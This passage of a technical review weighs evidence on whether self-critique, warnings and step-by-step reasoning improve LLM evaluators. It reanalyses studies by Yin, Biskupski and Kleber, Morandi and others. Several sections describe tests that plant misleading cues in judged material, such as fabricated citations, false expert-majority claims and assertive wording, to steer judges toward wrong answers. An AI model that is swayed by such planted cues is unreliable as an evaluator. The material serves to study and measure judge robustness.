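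The finding matters for self-reflection because critiques are full of such phrases. An evaluator that writes "on reflection, I may have been too generous" might lower its verdict because of the wording, without having found a fault. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the researchers put the phrase into the material under evaluation and not into the model's own review. A direct test would give the evaluator a critique that uses the language of reconsideration but contains no findings, and count how many verdicts changed.

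*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested similar cues on 17 models, as well as longer additions that argued for the wrong answer. A bare claim that most experts preferred the wrong answer misled the models most. A made-up change of mind, in which the added text first favoured the right answer and then rejected it, misled them less. In the published examples, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the planted claim about experts in its own reasoning before choosing the wrong answer.

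The follow-up used a more specific reflection prompt, which told the model to check whether superficial features were influencing it, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether it had considered all the relevant information. The last check concerns breadth, so the prompt includes a little of both techniques. With short cues such as "let me think", the prompt raised the reasoning models' accuracy on chemistry by 4 to 10 points, while the ordinary models changed by between −2 and +1. This is better evidence that reasoning models benefit more, though only on chemistry.

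On Truthy-DPO, reflection appeared to lower the reasoning models' scores by up to 8 points, and Wang, Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that it can backfire on subjective tasks. The whole drop comes from OpenAI's o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models averaged 65% before reflection and 66% after. In the tests with short cues, the wrong answer always came second, so a model that always picks the first answer would score 100%. The drop therefore looks more like o1-mini switching its preference from the first answer to the second than judging the answers less well.

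### A separate critique of the verdict

Yin and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, tested reflection as a separate step. Their judges were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The procedure takes three calls:

1. The judge chooses an answer and gives no explanation.
2. The same model sees the question, the answers, its choice and a definition of the bias under test. It reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the choice, and may conclude "yes" only if there is clear evidence.
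3. The judge sees its earlier choice and the critique, and chooses again.

They compared this with a warning in the first prompt that describes the bias and tells the judge to disregard the cue. The warning needs only one call.

They also compared it with a bias detector that Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. The detector is a separate language model that reads a judge's verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained it on about 1,670 analyses covering four biases. In their own tests on eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points across three of those biases. The analysis helped more than the label. On a test of verbosity bias, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when given only the label and to 91.2% when also given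 the analysis.

Yin and colleagues reused those four tests, which cover position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias. In the sentiment test, the wrong options are cheerful in tone and the right one is gloomy. They also added three tests in which the wrong answer has fabricated citations (authority), very assertive wording (confidence) or polished mathematical layout (formatting), and the right answer has a plain or hesitant style. Each of the seven tests has 500 items.

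The table gives averages over the three judges. The figures are accuracy, except for position bias, where they are consistency between the two orders. The last three columns show the change in points from the ordinary prompt:

| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5% | −0.1 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Position | 83.7% | +1.6 | +2.2 | −10.8 |
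| Bandwagon | 91.3% | +2.5 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Sentiment | 83.8% | +2.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Authority | 67.0% | +15.7 | +10.5 | +6.5 |
| Confidence | 94.7% | +2.4 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| Formatting | 94.7% | −0.6 | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| Mean | 86.2% | +3.4 | +4.6 | +0.5 |

Self-critique improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Gemma, the weakest judge, accounted for more than half of the total gain, including a rise from 76.4% to 91.6% on verbosity. Claude gained 3.0 points on average. This pattern is consistent with the break-even formula.

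The trained detector did worse than self-critique in every combination but one. Yin and colleagues emphasise that it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases on the three new biases, which were not in its training. However, unfamiliar biases can't fully explain its poor results, because its biggest failure was on position bias, one of the four biases covered in its training. There it lowered the consistency of all three judges, with Gemma's falling from 83.7% to 60.4%.

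### Warning before the verdict or critique after it

On authority bias, the warning beat self-critique by 6 points with Claude and 9 with Gemma, but by less than half a point with gpt-oss-120b. With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 items wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of them (26%) and made none of the 394 correct verdicts wrong. With the warning, Claude got 62 of the 106 right. Its accuracy with the warning was 90.6%, which implies that it got three items wrong that it had judged correctly with the ordinary prompt.

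Self-critique corrected fewer errors, even though the critic often noticed what was wrong. In one item, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The judge chose an answer saying that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism over one hesitantly saying that the two aren't linked. In its critique, the model wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but decided that the judge had probably picked the answer for its relevance and not for its citation. It labelled the verdict unbiased, and the wrong choice stood.

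The critic had found the decisive fact, but its instructions were to decide whether authority bias had influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict was right. The judge also gives no reasons for its first choice, so the critic can only guess at them. The instruction to treat doubtful cases as unbiased would tend to keep both the correction rate and the damage rate low. A critic that checked the chosen answer against the facts might have corrected more of the 106, though it might also have changed some correct verdicts to wrong ones.

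The warning had much less effect outside authority bias. It raised the other six results by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for self-critique, and lowered the score in 7 of the 21 combinations. Yang, Bao and colleagues had also tried a warning, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Their warning changed the scores for position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias by between −0.5 and +2.4 points.

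The verbosity test suggests why warnings help with some biases and not others. In its items, the right answer is just a number and the wrong one is a worked solution to the same maths problem. A judge warned to disregard length still has to work out which number is right, and it can do that in the critique. In the authority test, the judge can often recall the relevant fact, as Claude did about Wakefield, so a warning to disregard citations may be enough.

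Nothing prevents a developer from using both, but Yin and colleagues leave the combination for future work.

### What happens when nobody names the bias

In each of these tests, the critic knew which bias to look for. A shop that evaluates chatbot replies wouldn't know whether the next wrong reply will be too long, too confident or too neatly formatted. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two other critiques with Claude. One asked whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. The other defined all seven biases without saying which one applied. The table shows the change from the ordinary prompt, in points:

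| Bias | Bias named | All seven listed | No bias named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +4.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Position | +5.2 | +2.8 | +5.8 |
| Bandwagon | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Authority | +5.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Confidence | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Formatting | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mean | +3.1 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

On average, a general critique produces 56% of the gain from a critique that names the bias, though Yin and colleagues call it nearly as effective. Most of the general critique's gain comes from position and sentiment bias. For the other five biases together, it produces only about a fifth of the gain from naming the bias.

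The review prompt names the bias, which gives it information that the ordinary first prompt lacks. Huang and colleagues had criticised *Self-Refine* for a similar difference between its prompts. The warning also names the bias, so it is a fairer baseline than the ordinary prompt. In the main experiment, self-critique beats the ordinary prompt by an average of 4.6 points and the warning by 1.2, and it takes two more calls than the warning.

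The list of seven biases resembles a set of sub-questions for the review. It recovered most of the gain on verbosity bias and all of it on authority bias, where the general critique recovered little. This fits the idea that reviews work better when the prompt specifies what to check. But the list did worse than the general critique on position and bandwagon bias, and the comparison covers only one model.

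### The influence of the first verdict

A judge might also defend a verdict because it recognises the verdict as its own. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude in one version that the verdict under review was its own and in the other that it came from a different model, keeping everything else the same. The results differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias, and the average over the seven tests was 93.9% in both versions.

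Tsui measured the blind spot in a different setting, where the model continued from a response that already contained the mistake. Claude received a one-line verdict in a new prompt, with no reasoning to continue, whichever author the prompt named. The control rules out a preference for verdicts labeled as its own, but doesn't show how Claude would review a long assessment from earlier in the same conversation.

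In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes the score a judge gives. They added a line to the prompt saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score, which they chose at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. The score therefore revealed nothing about the text, which was the same with and without the line. Across 185,271 usable evaluations of 20 texts, seven of eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the line. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 on the five-point scale, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was under 0.1 points for three of the judges.

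The same happened when the prompt showed labels instead of scores. On company data with human labels, showing an earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label given in the prompt. In another test, of one model on one task with numerical scores, neither chain-of-thought nor an instruction to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect.

Yin and colleagues' judges see their earlier choice both when they write the critique and when they choose again. If this anchors them, they will correct fewer errors. Suppose a review would otherwise correct 30% of wrong verdicts and spoil 5% of right ones. If anchoring cut the correction rate by 48%, the review would stop helping once 76% of first verdicts were right, instead of 86%. But anchoring could also protect right verdicts, and a real first verdict is right much more often than a random score.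 On authority bias, Claude corrected few wrong verdicts and spoiled no right ones. Anchoring could explain this, but so could the cautious instructions to the critic. Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the first verdict from the judge when it chooses again.

### Other explanations for the gains

Yin and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the judge tries again without criticizing its verdict. Self-critique uses three calls, and the second is the only one in the experiment in which the judge is told to write out its reasoning. Under the ordinary prompt and the warning, it is told not to explain its choice. Some or all of the gain might therefore come from reasoning at length rather than from self-criticism. The judges ran with their default reasoning settings, so they may also have reasoned before the first verdict, which would weaken this explanation. A suitable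 control would let the judge reason step by step, choose, and then reconsider under a neutral instruction that doesn't mention bias.

Five of the 20 improvements are also small, at 2 points or less. Claude improved on only two of 500 items for confidence bias and four for formatting. When the critique names position bias, Claude's consistency is 91.8% in the main results but 92.6% in the comparison with unnamed biases, even though the condition appears to be the same. The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because 20 of the 21 differences are improvements and several exceed 10 points. However, the three judges saw the same items, so the 21 results aren't independent.

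The greatest uncertainty is how reflection affects verdicts on ordinary items, which have no injected cue. In the tests with injected cues, the cue always favours the wrong answer, so distrusting it always helps. In real use, the reply that cites a source is often the correct one. If a chatbot tells a customer "14 days, under section 3 of our returns policy", an evaluator watching for authority bias might mark the reply down for its citation.

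Yang, Bao and colleagues showed that learned distrust can make a bias detector reject correct answers. They built test sets in which the longer answer, or the one reportedly favored by a majority, was always correct. A detector they had trained only on bias labels, without written analyses, had learned to prefer short answers and minority opinions, and its accuracy fell to zero on the set with longer correct answers. The detector trained on written analyses stayed accurate. Yin and colleagues ran no comparable test on self-critique or on the warning.

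Even slightly worse verdicts on ordinary items could cancel the benefit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies contain a misleading cue of the kind in these tests. A gain of 4.6 points on those 50 would correct about two verdicts, and a net loss of a quarter of a point on the other 950 would offset that. A loss of that size is plausible, since a second pass lowered F1 in Biskupski and Kleber's experiment.

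## Experiments that cross step-by-step judging with self-reflection

To find out whether self-reflection adds anything to step-by-step judging, an experiment has to vary both on the same items. Biskupski and Kleber come close to this for verdicts made without injected cues. They added a second pass to verdicts that models had reached with three different prompts. Their 534 items cover eight tasks, including spotting harmful advice, malware and untrue answers. Every verdict is one of two labels, and a single annotator supplied the correct label for each item.

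### A second pass after three kinds of first verdict

Biskupski and Kleber started with five prompts and tried them all on reduced versions of the test sets:

| Prompt | What the evaluator does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, verdict first | Gives a label, then explains it in up to 50 words | Dropped: slightly worse than the next prompt |
| Basic | Explains in up to 50 words, then gives the label | Kept |
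| Detailed criteria | The same, with a list of rules to apply | Kept |
| Chain of thought | The same, with the rules and worked examples | Kept |
| Self-assessment | Applies the rules, writes its own reply, compares, and checks its evaluation | Dropped: worse and less consistent |

The two basic prompts differ only in whether the explanation or the verdict comes first, so comparing them is the study's cleanest test of reasoning. Explaining first helped slightly on average, mostly in smaller models. However, the 50-word limit leaves little room for reasoning in any of the three surviving prompts.

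The detailed-criteria prompt isn't full decomposition either. For harmful advice it lists five rules, including one that allows a reply to dodge the question and one that disregards good intentions. The evaluator mentions a rule only if its decision depends on it, so it could return a verdict after considering only two of the five without the output showing this.

On the full test sets, models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the chain-of-thought prompt, and GPT-4o reached the highest F1, 0.96. Smaller open models generally did better with one of the simpler prompts, as did GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though Qwen2.5 14B did best with chain-of-thought. The longer chain-of-thought prompt also led to formatting errors on the jailbreak items, where models of up to 32 billion parameters returned only 74–85% of their outputs in the required format.

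For the second pass, Biskupski and Kleber used five fast models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma2 9B, Mistral-NeMo 12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and GPT-4o. Each model reviewed its own first verdicts from the three surviving prompts, and nearly all of the 18 model-prompt combinations got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 of F1 on average. The two smallest models lost the most. An automated summary of the paper gives the largest drops as 0.87 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.90 to 0.72 for Gemma2 9B.

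The exceptions included one combination with a chain-of-thought first verdict, and Gemini 1.5 Flash with the detailed-criteria prompt. Both gains were minimal. According to the breadth-and-depth argument, a review should help more after a structured first verdict than after a basic one, but gains this small don't support that. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that a second pass is ineffective for LLM evaluators and costs more.

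### How far the negative result reaches

For the stronger models, the evidence of harm is weak. A change of 0.01 on 534 items is about five verdicts. If the review corrected three verdicts and spoiled eight, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time even if corrections and damage were equally likely. The same models' verdicts also vary slightly between runs on identical inputs. When Biskupski and Kleber ran their 12 best models five times, most gave consistent verdicts on more than 99% of items, but the lowest figure was 95.5%. A 1% disagreement is also about five verdicts, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel.

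The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single drop. If the review had no effect, roughly half the 18 combinations should have improved. The combinations share items and models, so they aren't independent, but such a one-sided result still makes a hidden benefit unlikely. It's fairly safe to conclude that this review didn't help GPT-4o, though the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

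GPT-4o also had very little room to improve. The two labels are about equally common in each test set, so an F1 of 0.96 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 96%, or 21 wrong verdicts. By the break-even formula, the review would have to correct wrong verdicts at more than 24 times the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong. Some of those 21 verdicts may not be mistakes, and a perfect review would leave those unchanged without raising the score. When Biskupski and Kleber audited GPT-4o's explanations, they rated up to 98% as high quality and attributed the rest to a reading of the task that differed from the annotator's.

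Harder items might give a different result. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reflection helped on harder questions even where a fair share of ChatGPT's first answers were right. That finding is about answering questions rather than judging answers, but it suggests that a test on verdicts a strong model gets right 96% of the time is poorly suited to detecting a benefit.

A high starting score can't explain why the small models' scores fell so far. If F1 is a rough stand-in for accuracy, a fall from 0.87 to 0.59 means the review spoiled at least 32% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct verdicts, and more if it corrected any wrong ones. Formatting errors may account for part of this loss. In the second pass, Qwen2.5 7B produced many more badly formatted outputs on the longest items, which were the jailbreaks and the truthfulness questions with reference answers. If the scoring treats an unreadable output as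 a wrong verdict, a developer could recover some of the loss by keeping the first verdict whenever the review is unreadable.

The review prompt may have caused more of the damage. The reviewer may mark an assessment "correct" only if its reasoning makes sense, it contains no errors, and the reviewer agrees with the verdict, so a right verdict with a bad explanation fails. Biskupski and Kleber print an example in which a user asks how to steal valuable artwork and a chatbot refuses. Qwen2.5 7B correctly labels the refusal "not_illegal", but its explanation wrongly says that the reply gives some information on how to identify such works. A careful reviewer would find that error. If it then marked the assessment "not_correct" and supplied a new label, the only other label would be the wrong one. The example doesn't show an actual failed review, but such cases can't be rare, since 14–20% of Qwen2.5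 7B's explanations in the audit fell short of high quality, while many of its verdicts were right.

The order of the output also matters. The reviewer first labels the initial verdict "correct" or "not_correct", and explains itself only if it chooses "not_correct". Putting the decision before the explanation had done slightly worse with the basic prompts. The premise about depth assumes that a review tests the first findings, but a reviewer could satisfy this prompt without testing any. In Yin and colleagues' bias tests, by contrast, the critic reasoned step by step before it concluded anything, and most results improved, though those items contained planted cues and the prompt named them.

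### When the first explanation persuades the reviewer

The reviewer in Biskupski and Kleber's experiment reads the whole first output, including the explanation. This helps if the explanation exposes a mistake, as when an evaluator quotes the refund policy's line about clothing, but hurts if the explanation argues convincingly for a wrong verdict. Elaraby and Litman had found that Mistral nearly always followed a rewritten explanation to the wrong score. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluators that handle images as well as text.

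Research on "reasoning chains" in judging often concerns the reasoning of the model being evaluated, rather than the judge's own. A summary on OpenTrain AI describes an April 2026 study that considers showing the judge the answering model's reasoning along with its answer, because judges may lack the information to tell whether an answer is correct. If the support chatbot wrote "the policy allows 30 days" before its reply, the evaluator would see that line too. Results about such chains wouldn't establish how a judge treats its own earlier reasoning.

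A reviewer that is persuaded by every explanation changes no verdicts, so F1 stays the same. This could explain why GPT-4o gained nothing from the second pass. It does not explain the small models' results, because they must have changed many correct verdicts or failed to return readable ones. Hiding the first explanation from the small models might remove false grounds for reversing a verdict, but it would also remove the reasoning that the review is supposed to check.

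The choice of models also limits the result. Four of the six did no better with the chain-of-thought prompt, so the study provides little evidence on whether review helps where step-by-step judging already works. The models that gained from that prompt include Qwen2.5 14B and several with at least 32 billion parameters, but only GPT-4o among them was tested with the second pass. All six models date from 2024.

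The result applies directly to developers who use a small model with this review prompt, and they should drop the second pass. With a strong model on easy two-label tasks, the extra call appears to have no benefit. Showing that second passes don't work for evaluators in general would require tests on harder verdicts, with a reviewer that reasons before it decides.

### Writing an answer before judging one

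The self-assessment prompt is closer to the combined condition because the rules, the comparison and the self-criticism all come before the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber based it on SocREval, a method by He, Zhang and Roth in which a model judges chains of reasoning without a reference answer.

On the reduced test sets, the prompt's results were worse overall and less consistent across models than those of the detailed-criteria prompt it builds on, and its outputs were longer and more expensive. Biskupski and Kleber then dropped the prompt and never ran it on the full sets.

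The problem may come from having the evaluator write its own reply first, rather than from the self-criticism. That step suits many of these items poorly. If a user asks how to attack someone and take their money, a well-behaved model will refuse, and its refusal becomes the reference. But a reply can differ from a refusal without being harmful. In the refund case, the reference itself may be wrong. If the evaluator misreads the policy and writes "you have 30 days", the chatbot's wrong reply will match its own, and the evaluator will have little reason to recheck the policy during its review.

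In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how much a judge's verdicts depend on its own answers. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks, then decide whether the answers of three other, mostly weaker models were correct. At first sight, models seem much better at judging answers to questions they can answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments had an F1 of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on those it hadn't.

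Most of that gap is misleading. The judges tended to accept answers, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted a share about 20 points higher than the share that was correct. A lenient judge does well wherever most answers are right, which is also where the judge itself is likely to know the answer. Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. For each item, let G be 1 if the judge's own answer is right, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it judged is right (each is otherwise 0). With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these:

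partial correlation of G and J given A = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

A value of zero means that, with A held fixed, whether the judge's own answer is right has no linear relation to whether its verdict is right. The correlation was generally weak with ordinary chain-of-thought judging. It rose by an average of 0.35 when the judge received its own answer as a reference.

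Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a developer can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But the link could be closer either because verdicts improve where the judge's answer is right or because they get worse where it is wrong. The average correlation doesn't distinguish these explanations, so it supports the worry about wrong references only indirectly.

The net effect would depend on how often the judge's own answer is right. As an invented example, suppose that using this answer as a reference raises verdict accuracy from 85% to 92% when the answer is right and lowers it from 60% to 45% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy would then rise from 80% to 82.6% for a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly, but fall from 72.5% to 68.5% for one that answers half of them correctly. The same prompt could therefore help on familiar material and hurt on the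 difficult cases for which a developer is most likely to want it.

### A critic that chooses among ten verdicts

The clearest positive result comes from a harder test. In *RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique*, Morandi (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right. The prompt tells the model to study the material, explain the topic to someone unfamiliar with it, return to the material to fill any gaps in the explanation, and then simplify. Morandi ran this ten times per pair, then had the same model critique all ten outputs. It listed the strengths and weaknesses of each, picked the most promising and wrote a final verdict.

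| Procedure | Calls per pair | Right verdicts out of 350 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 226 | 64.6% |
| Teaching prompt, one output | 1 | 259 | 74.0% |
| Teaching prompt, majority vote of ten | 10 | 272 | 77.7% |
| Teaching prompt, critic reads all ten | 11 | 275 | 78.6% |

The full procedure gains 14 points, but the critic accounts for only 0.9 of them, or three pairs (calculated from the published percentages). The 0.9-point gain is a more reliable measure of self-criticism than the 14-point gain, because the vote and the critic use the same ten outputs and differ by a single call. Few studies of reflection include such a fair baseline. Without the vote for comparison, the critic would appear to have added 4.6 points to a single output.

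Morandi argues that a critic can recover a correct verdict that only a minority of the outputs support, and reports that the critic was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the vote. That count is inconsistent with the critic's overall gain of three pairs. With only two possible verdicts, the vote must have been right on the other six, so the critic should have gained 12. The critic also gave no readable verdict on 1.4% of pairs, about five, which counted as wrong. Even if the vote was right on all five, the critic should still have gained seven.

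The 9.4-point gain from the teaching prompt is harder to attribute to either technique. Looking for gaps in one's own explanation is already a form of self-criticism, so the second row of the table isn't step-by-step judging alone. Some of the gain may also come simply from writing at length before choosing. Morandi compared the teaching prompt with "let's think step by step", a structured rubric and a prompt to debate with itself, and found it 3 to 7 points better. But that pilot had 50 items, so the difference amounts to between one and four verdicts.

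The experiment has no condition in which a critic reviews plain verdicts, so it can't show whether the teaching prompt makes criticism more useful. It also differs from a second pass on one verdict, because a critic with ten outputs can compare arguments that reach opposite conclusions, much as the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment could compare two earlier answers. Morandi found groups of pairs on which all ten outputs made the same mistake, so the critic, like an ordinary self-reviewer, had no opposing argument to read.

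### Sub-questions followed by a refinement

*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the full combination. Its evaluator, ARJudge, writes questions specific to the instruction, compares two answers on each question, and passes the analyses to a "Refiner". The Refiner evaluates these analyses, refines them with a fresh look at what the instruction requires, and picks the better answer. In the main version, the model that writes the questions and analyses is specially trained. An ablation (a test that removes one component) replaced it with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that both stages relied on prompts alone.

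That version did worse than a plain prompt to the same model on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, LLMBar's adversarial items, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.5%.

The exception contrasts with *REIFE*, where judging fixed aspects in separate calls lowered accuracy on the same kind of item. One possible reason is that ARJudge's Refiner returns to the instruction in the last step, so it can disregard a polished answer's advantage in tone or fluency. A procedure that merges the aspects may let that advantage determine the verdict. Another possible reason is that ARJudge writes its questions for each instruction. *REIFE* also found a small gain from tailored questions, without any refinement. Xu and colleagues' comparison changes the questions and the refinement together, so it can't separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether a developer would want the method, since it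 lost accuracy on the four more ordinary sets.

The 2023 LLMBar paper tested a more selective kind of review. The evaluator judges each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, the model sees both and makes a final decision. Unlike ordinary self-reflection, this method doesn't review consistent verdicts, so it can't damage them, and when the verdicts do conflict, one of the two must be right. However, an evaluator that prefers the wrong answer in both orders never triggers the review. In the refund case, a judge that always chose the longer reply would be wrong both times and go unchecked.

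A broader review, which would look for what the first pass missed, remains untested on verdicts. Costa and colleagues propose reviewing a chain of reasoning from four preset angles. Their paper reports gains on arithmetic, common sense, ethical decisions and puzzles, but its introduction describes the results as "fabricated yet plausible", so they aren't evidence that the method works. It may still be worth trying.

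### What a four-arm experiment can show

A direct test would give the same replies to an evaluator under four conditions: neither technique, each one alone, and both. Neither Biskupski and Kleber nor Morandi had a model review verdicts it gave without reasoning. Yin and colleagues did, but only on items with injected cues, and they had no condition with sub-questions. Taking one condition from each study wouldn't work, because differences between the models and test items would obscure the effect.

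With all four arms, the quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the gain from reflection with sub-questions minus its gain without them:

interaction = (both − sub-questions only) − (reflection only − neither)

The invented figures from the breadth-and-depth model give the first row below. The other rows keep the first three arms the same and change only the result for the combination:

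| Neither | Sub-questions | Reflection | Both | Interaction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 67% | 54% | 86% | +7 | Each technique makes the other worth more |
| 42% | 67% | 54% | 79% | 0 | The benefits simply add up |
| 42% | 67% | 54% | 68% | −11 | Reflection mostly repeats what the sub-questions did |
| 42% | 67% | 54% | 60% | −19 | Reflection damages good sub-answers |

The combined prompt ranks first in three of the four rows. The last two rows show that reflection can add 12 points when used alone, but not help or do harm when the evaluator already uses sub-questions.

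Telling the first row from the second takes a lot of data. If each arm judged a different set of flawed replies, an experiment would need about 1,340 replies per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point interaction at the 5% significance level. Giving all four arms the same replies usually reduces that number, because it removes differences in difficulty between arms. Even so, Biskupski and Kleber's 534 items would probably be too few, since only about half carry the label the evaluator is trying to detect. An evaluator that is already 96% accurate couldn't show a 7-point interaction, because it has only 4 points left to gain.

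The researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or ratios. In the model behind the first row, reflection multiplies the share of flaws caught by about 1.29 with or without sub-questions, so the 7-point interaction appears only in percentage points. A developer cares about percentage points because they determine how many wrong refund replies reach customers. But a positive interaction on that scale may arise only because sub-questions give the review more relevant findings to work on, without improving the review itself.

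The design also needs two controls that most earlier experiments lack: a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens, like Morandi's, and a second look with a neutral prompt that doesn't ask for criticism.

In the arms with a review, researchers should record changes to sub-answers as well as to verdicts. In the refund example, they would then see whether the review changed a careless "yes" on the refund period, reversed a correct "no", or focused on politeness. The test set should also include good replies, so that an evaluator can't score well just by judging more harshly.

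## Comparisons with models trained to reason and check themselves

Reasoning models already do much of what a prompt combining chain-of-thought and self-reflection is meant to elicit. Before answering, they write a long chain of thought in which they often split up the problem, check intermediate results, and go back when one looks wrong. Developers can turn this behaviour off in some models, so comparing results with it on and off indirectly tests the combination. If the trained behaviour works well enough, it may make the separate prompts unnecessary.

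Models learn to check their own reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method, makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If three of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.375, so each right attempt is 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below. Attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes are right more often, so over many problems it learns to check more, even though the reward doesn't measure checking. Some smaller models learn instead by imitating chains of thought written by a larger reasoning model.

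The instruction "look for errors" calls for criticism of every verdict, including the right ones. In training, a model loses the reward if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, which creates pressure to keep the damage rate low as well as the correction rate high. However, the reward applies to the whole attempt, so it can also reinforce useless phrases that happen to appear in successful attempts. As with prompted reflection inside a single response, there is no first verdict from which to calculate either rate.

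### The same model with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose thinking can be turned on or off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a four-part benchmark, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent and its computation relative to the plain prompt. The means weight the four parts equally.

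| Setting | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3× |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0× |
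| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8× |

Thinking raised the mean score by about 10 points at all three model sizes. It took 1.8 times the computation in the two larger models and 2.2 times in the smallest. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model seven worked examples raised its score less than half as much and took over eight times the computation. About nine-tenths of that model's gain from thinking came from two parts of the benchmark, Chat Hard and Reasoning.

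On safety, the rubric beat thinking by 8 points in the largest model and by 13 in the middle one. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a policy, which the rubric spells out, including what counts as a proper refusal. This is a good reason to keep sub-questions even with a reasoning model, because the model can't work out by thinking which rules a developer wants it to apply. However, the smallest model did worse with the rubric than without it, so an evaluator needs some ability to use one. The main comparison also has no condition with both thinking and the rubric, so it doesn't show whether their benefits add up.

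The prompts for the non-thinking models also don't include a plain request to reason step by step, so some of the 10 points may come from reasoning of any kind rather than from training in self-checking.

Relative computation also understates the delay, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with thinking on wrote about 3,300 tokens of reasoning and took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. A decision model of the same size, which returns a verdict without reasoning, took 0.7 seconds. The thinking model scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as the much stronger GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

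Other paired comparisons also find that the gain depends on the task and the model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports the clearest gains in domains that need a lot of reasoning. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, thinking helped smaller models more than larger ones, and it helped more on verifiable reasoning tasks than on open-ended ones.

For models that already reason, the amount of reasoning may matter little. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. These scores left little room for improvement, but accuracy was also almost equal on ambiguous items, at 64.2% with default effort and 64.5% with low effort.

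### Small reasoning models against larger trained judges

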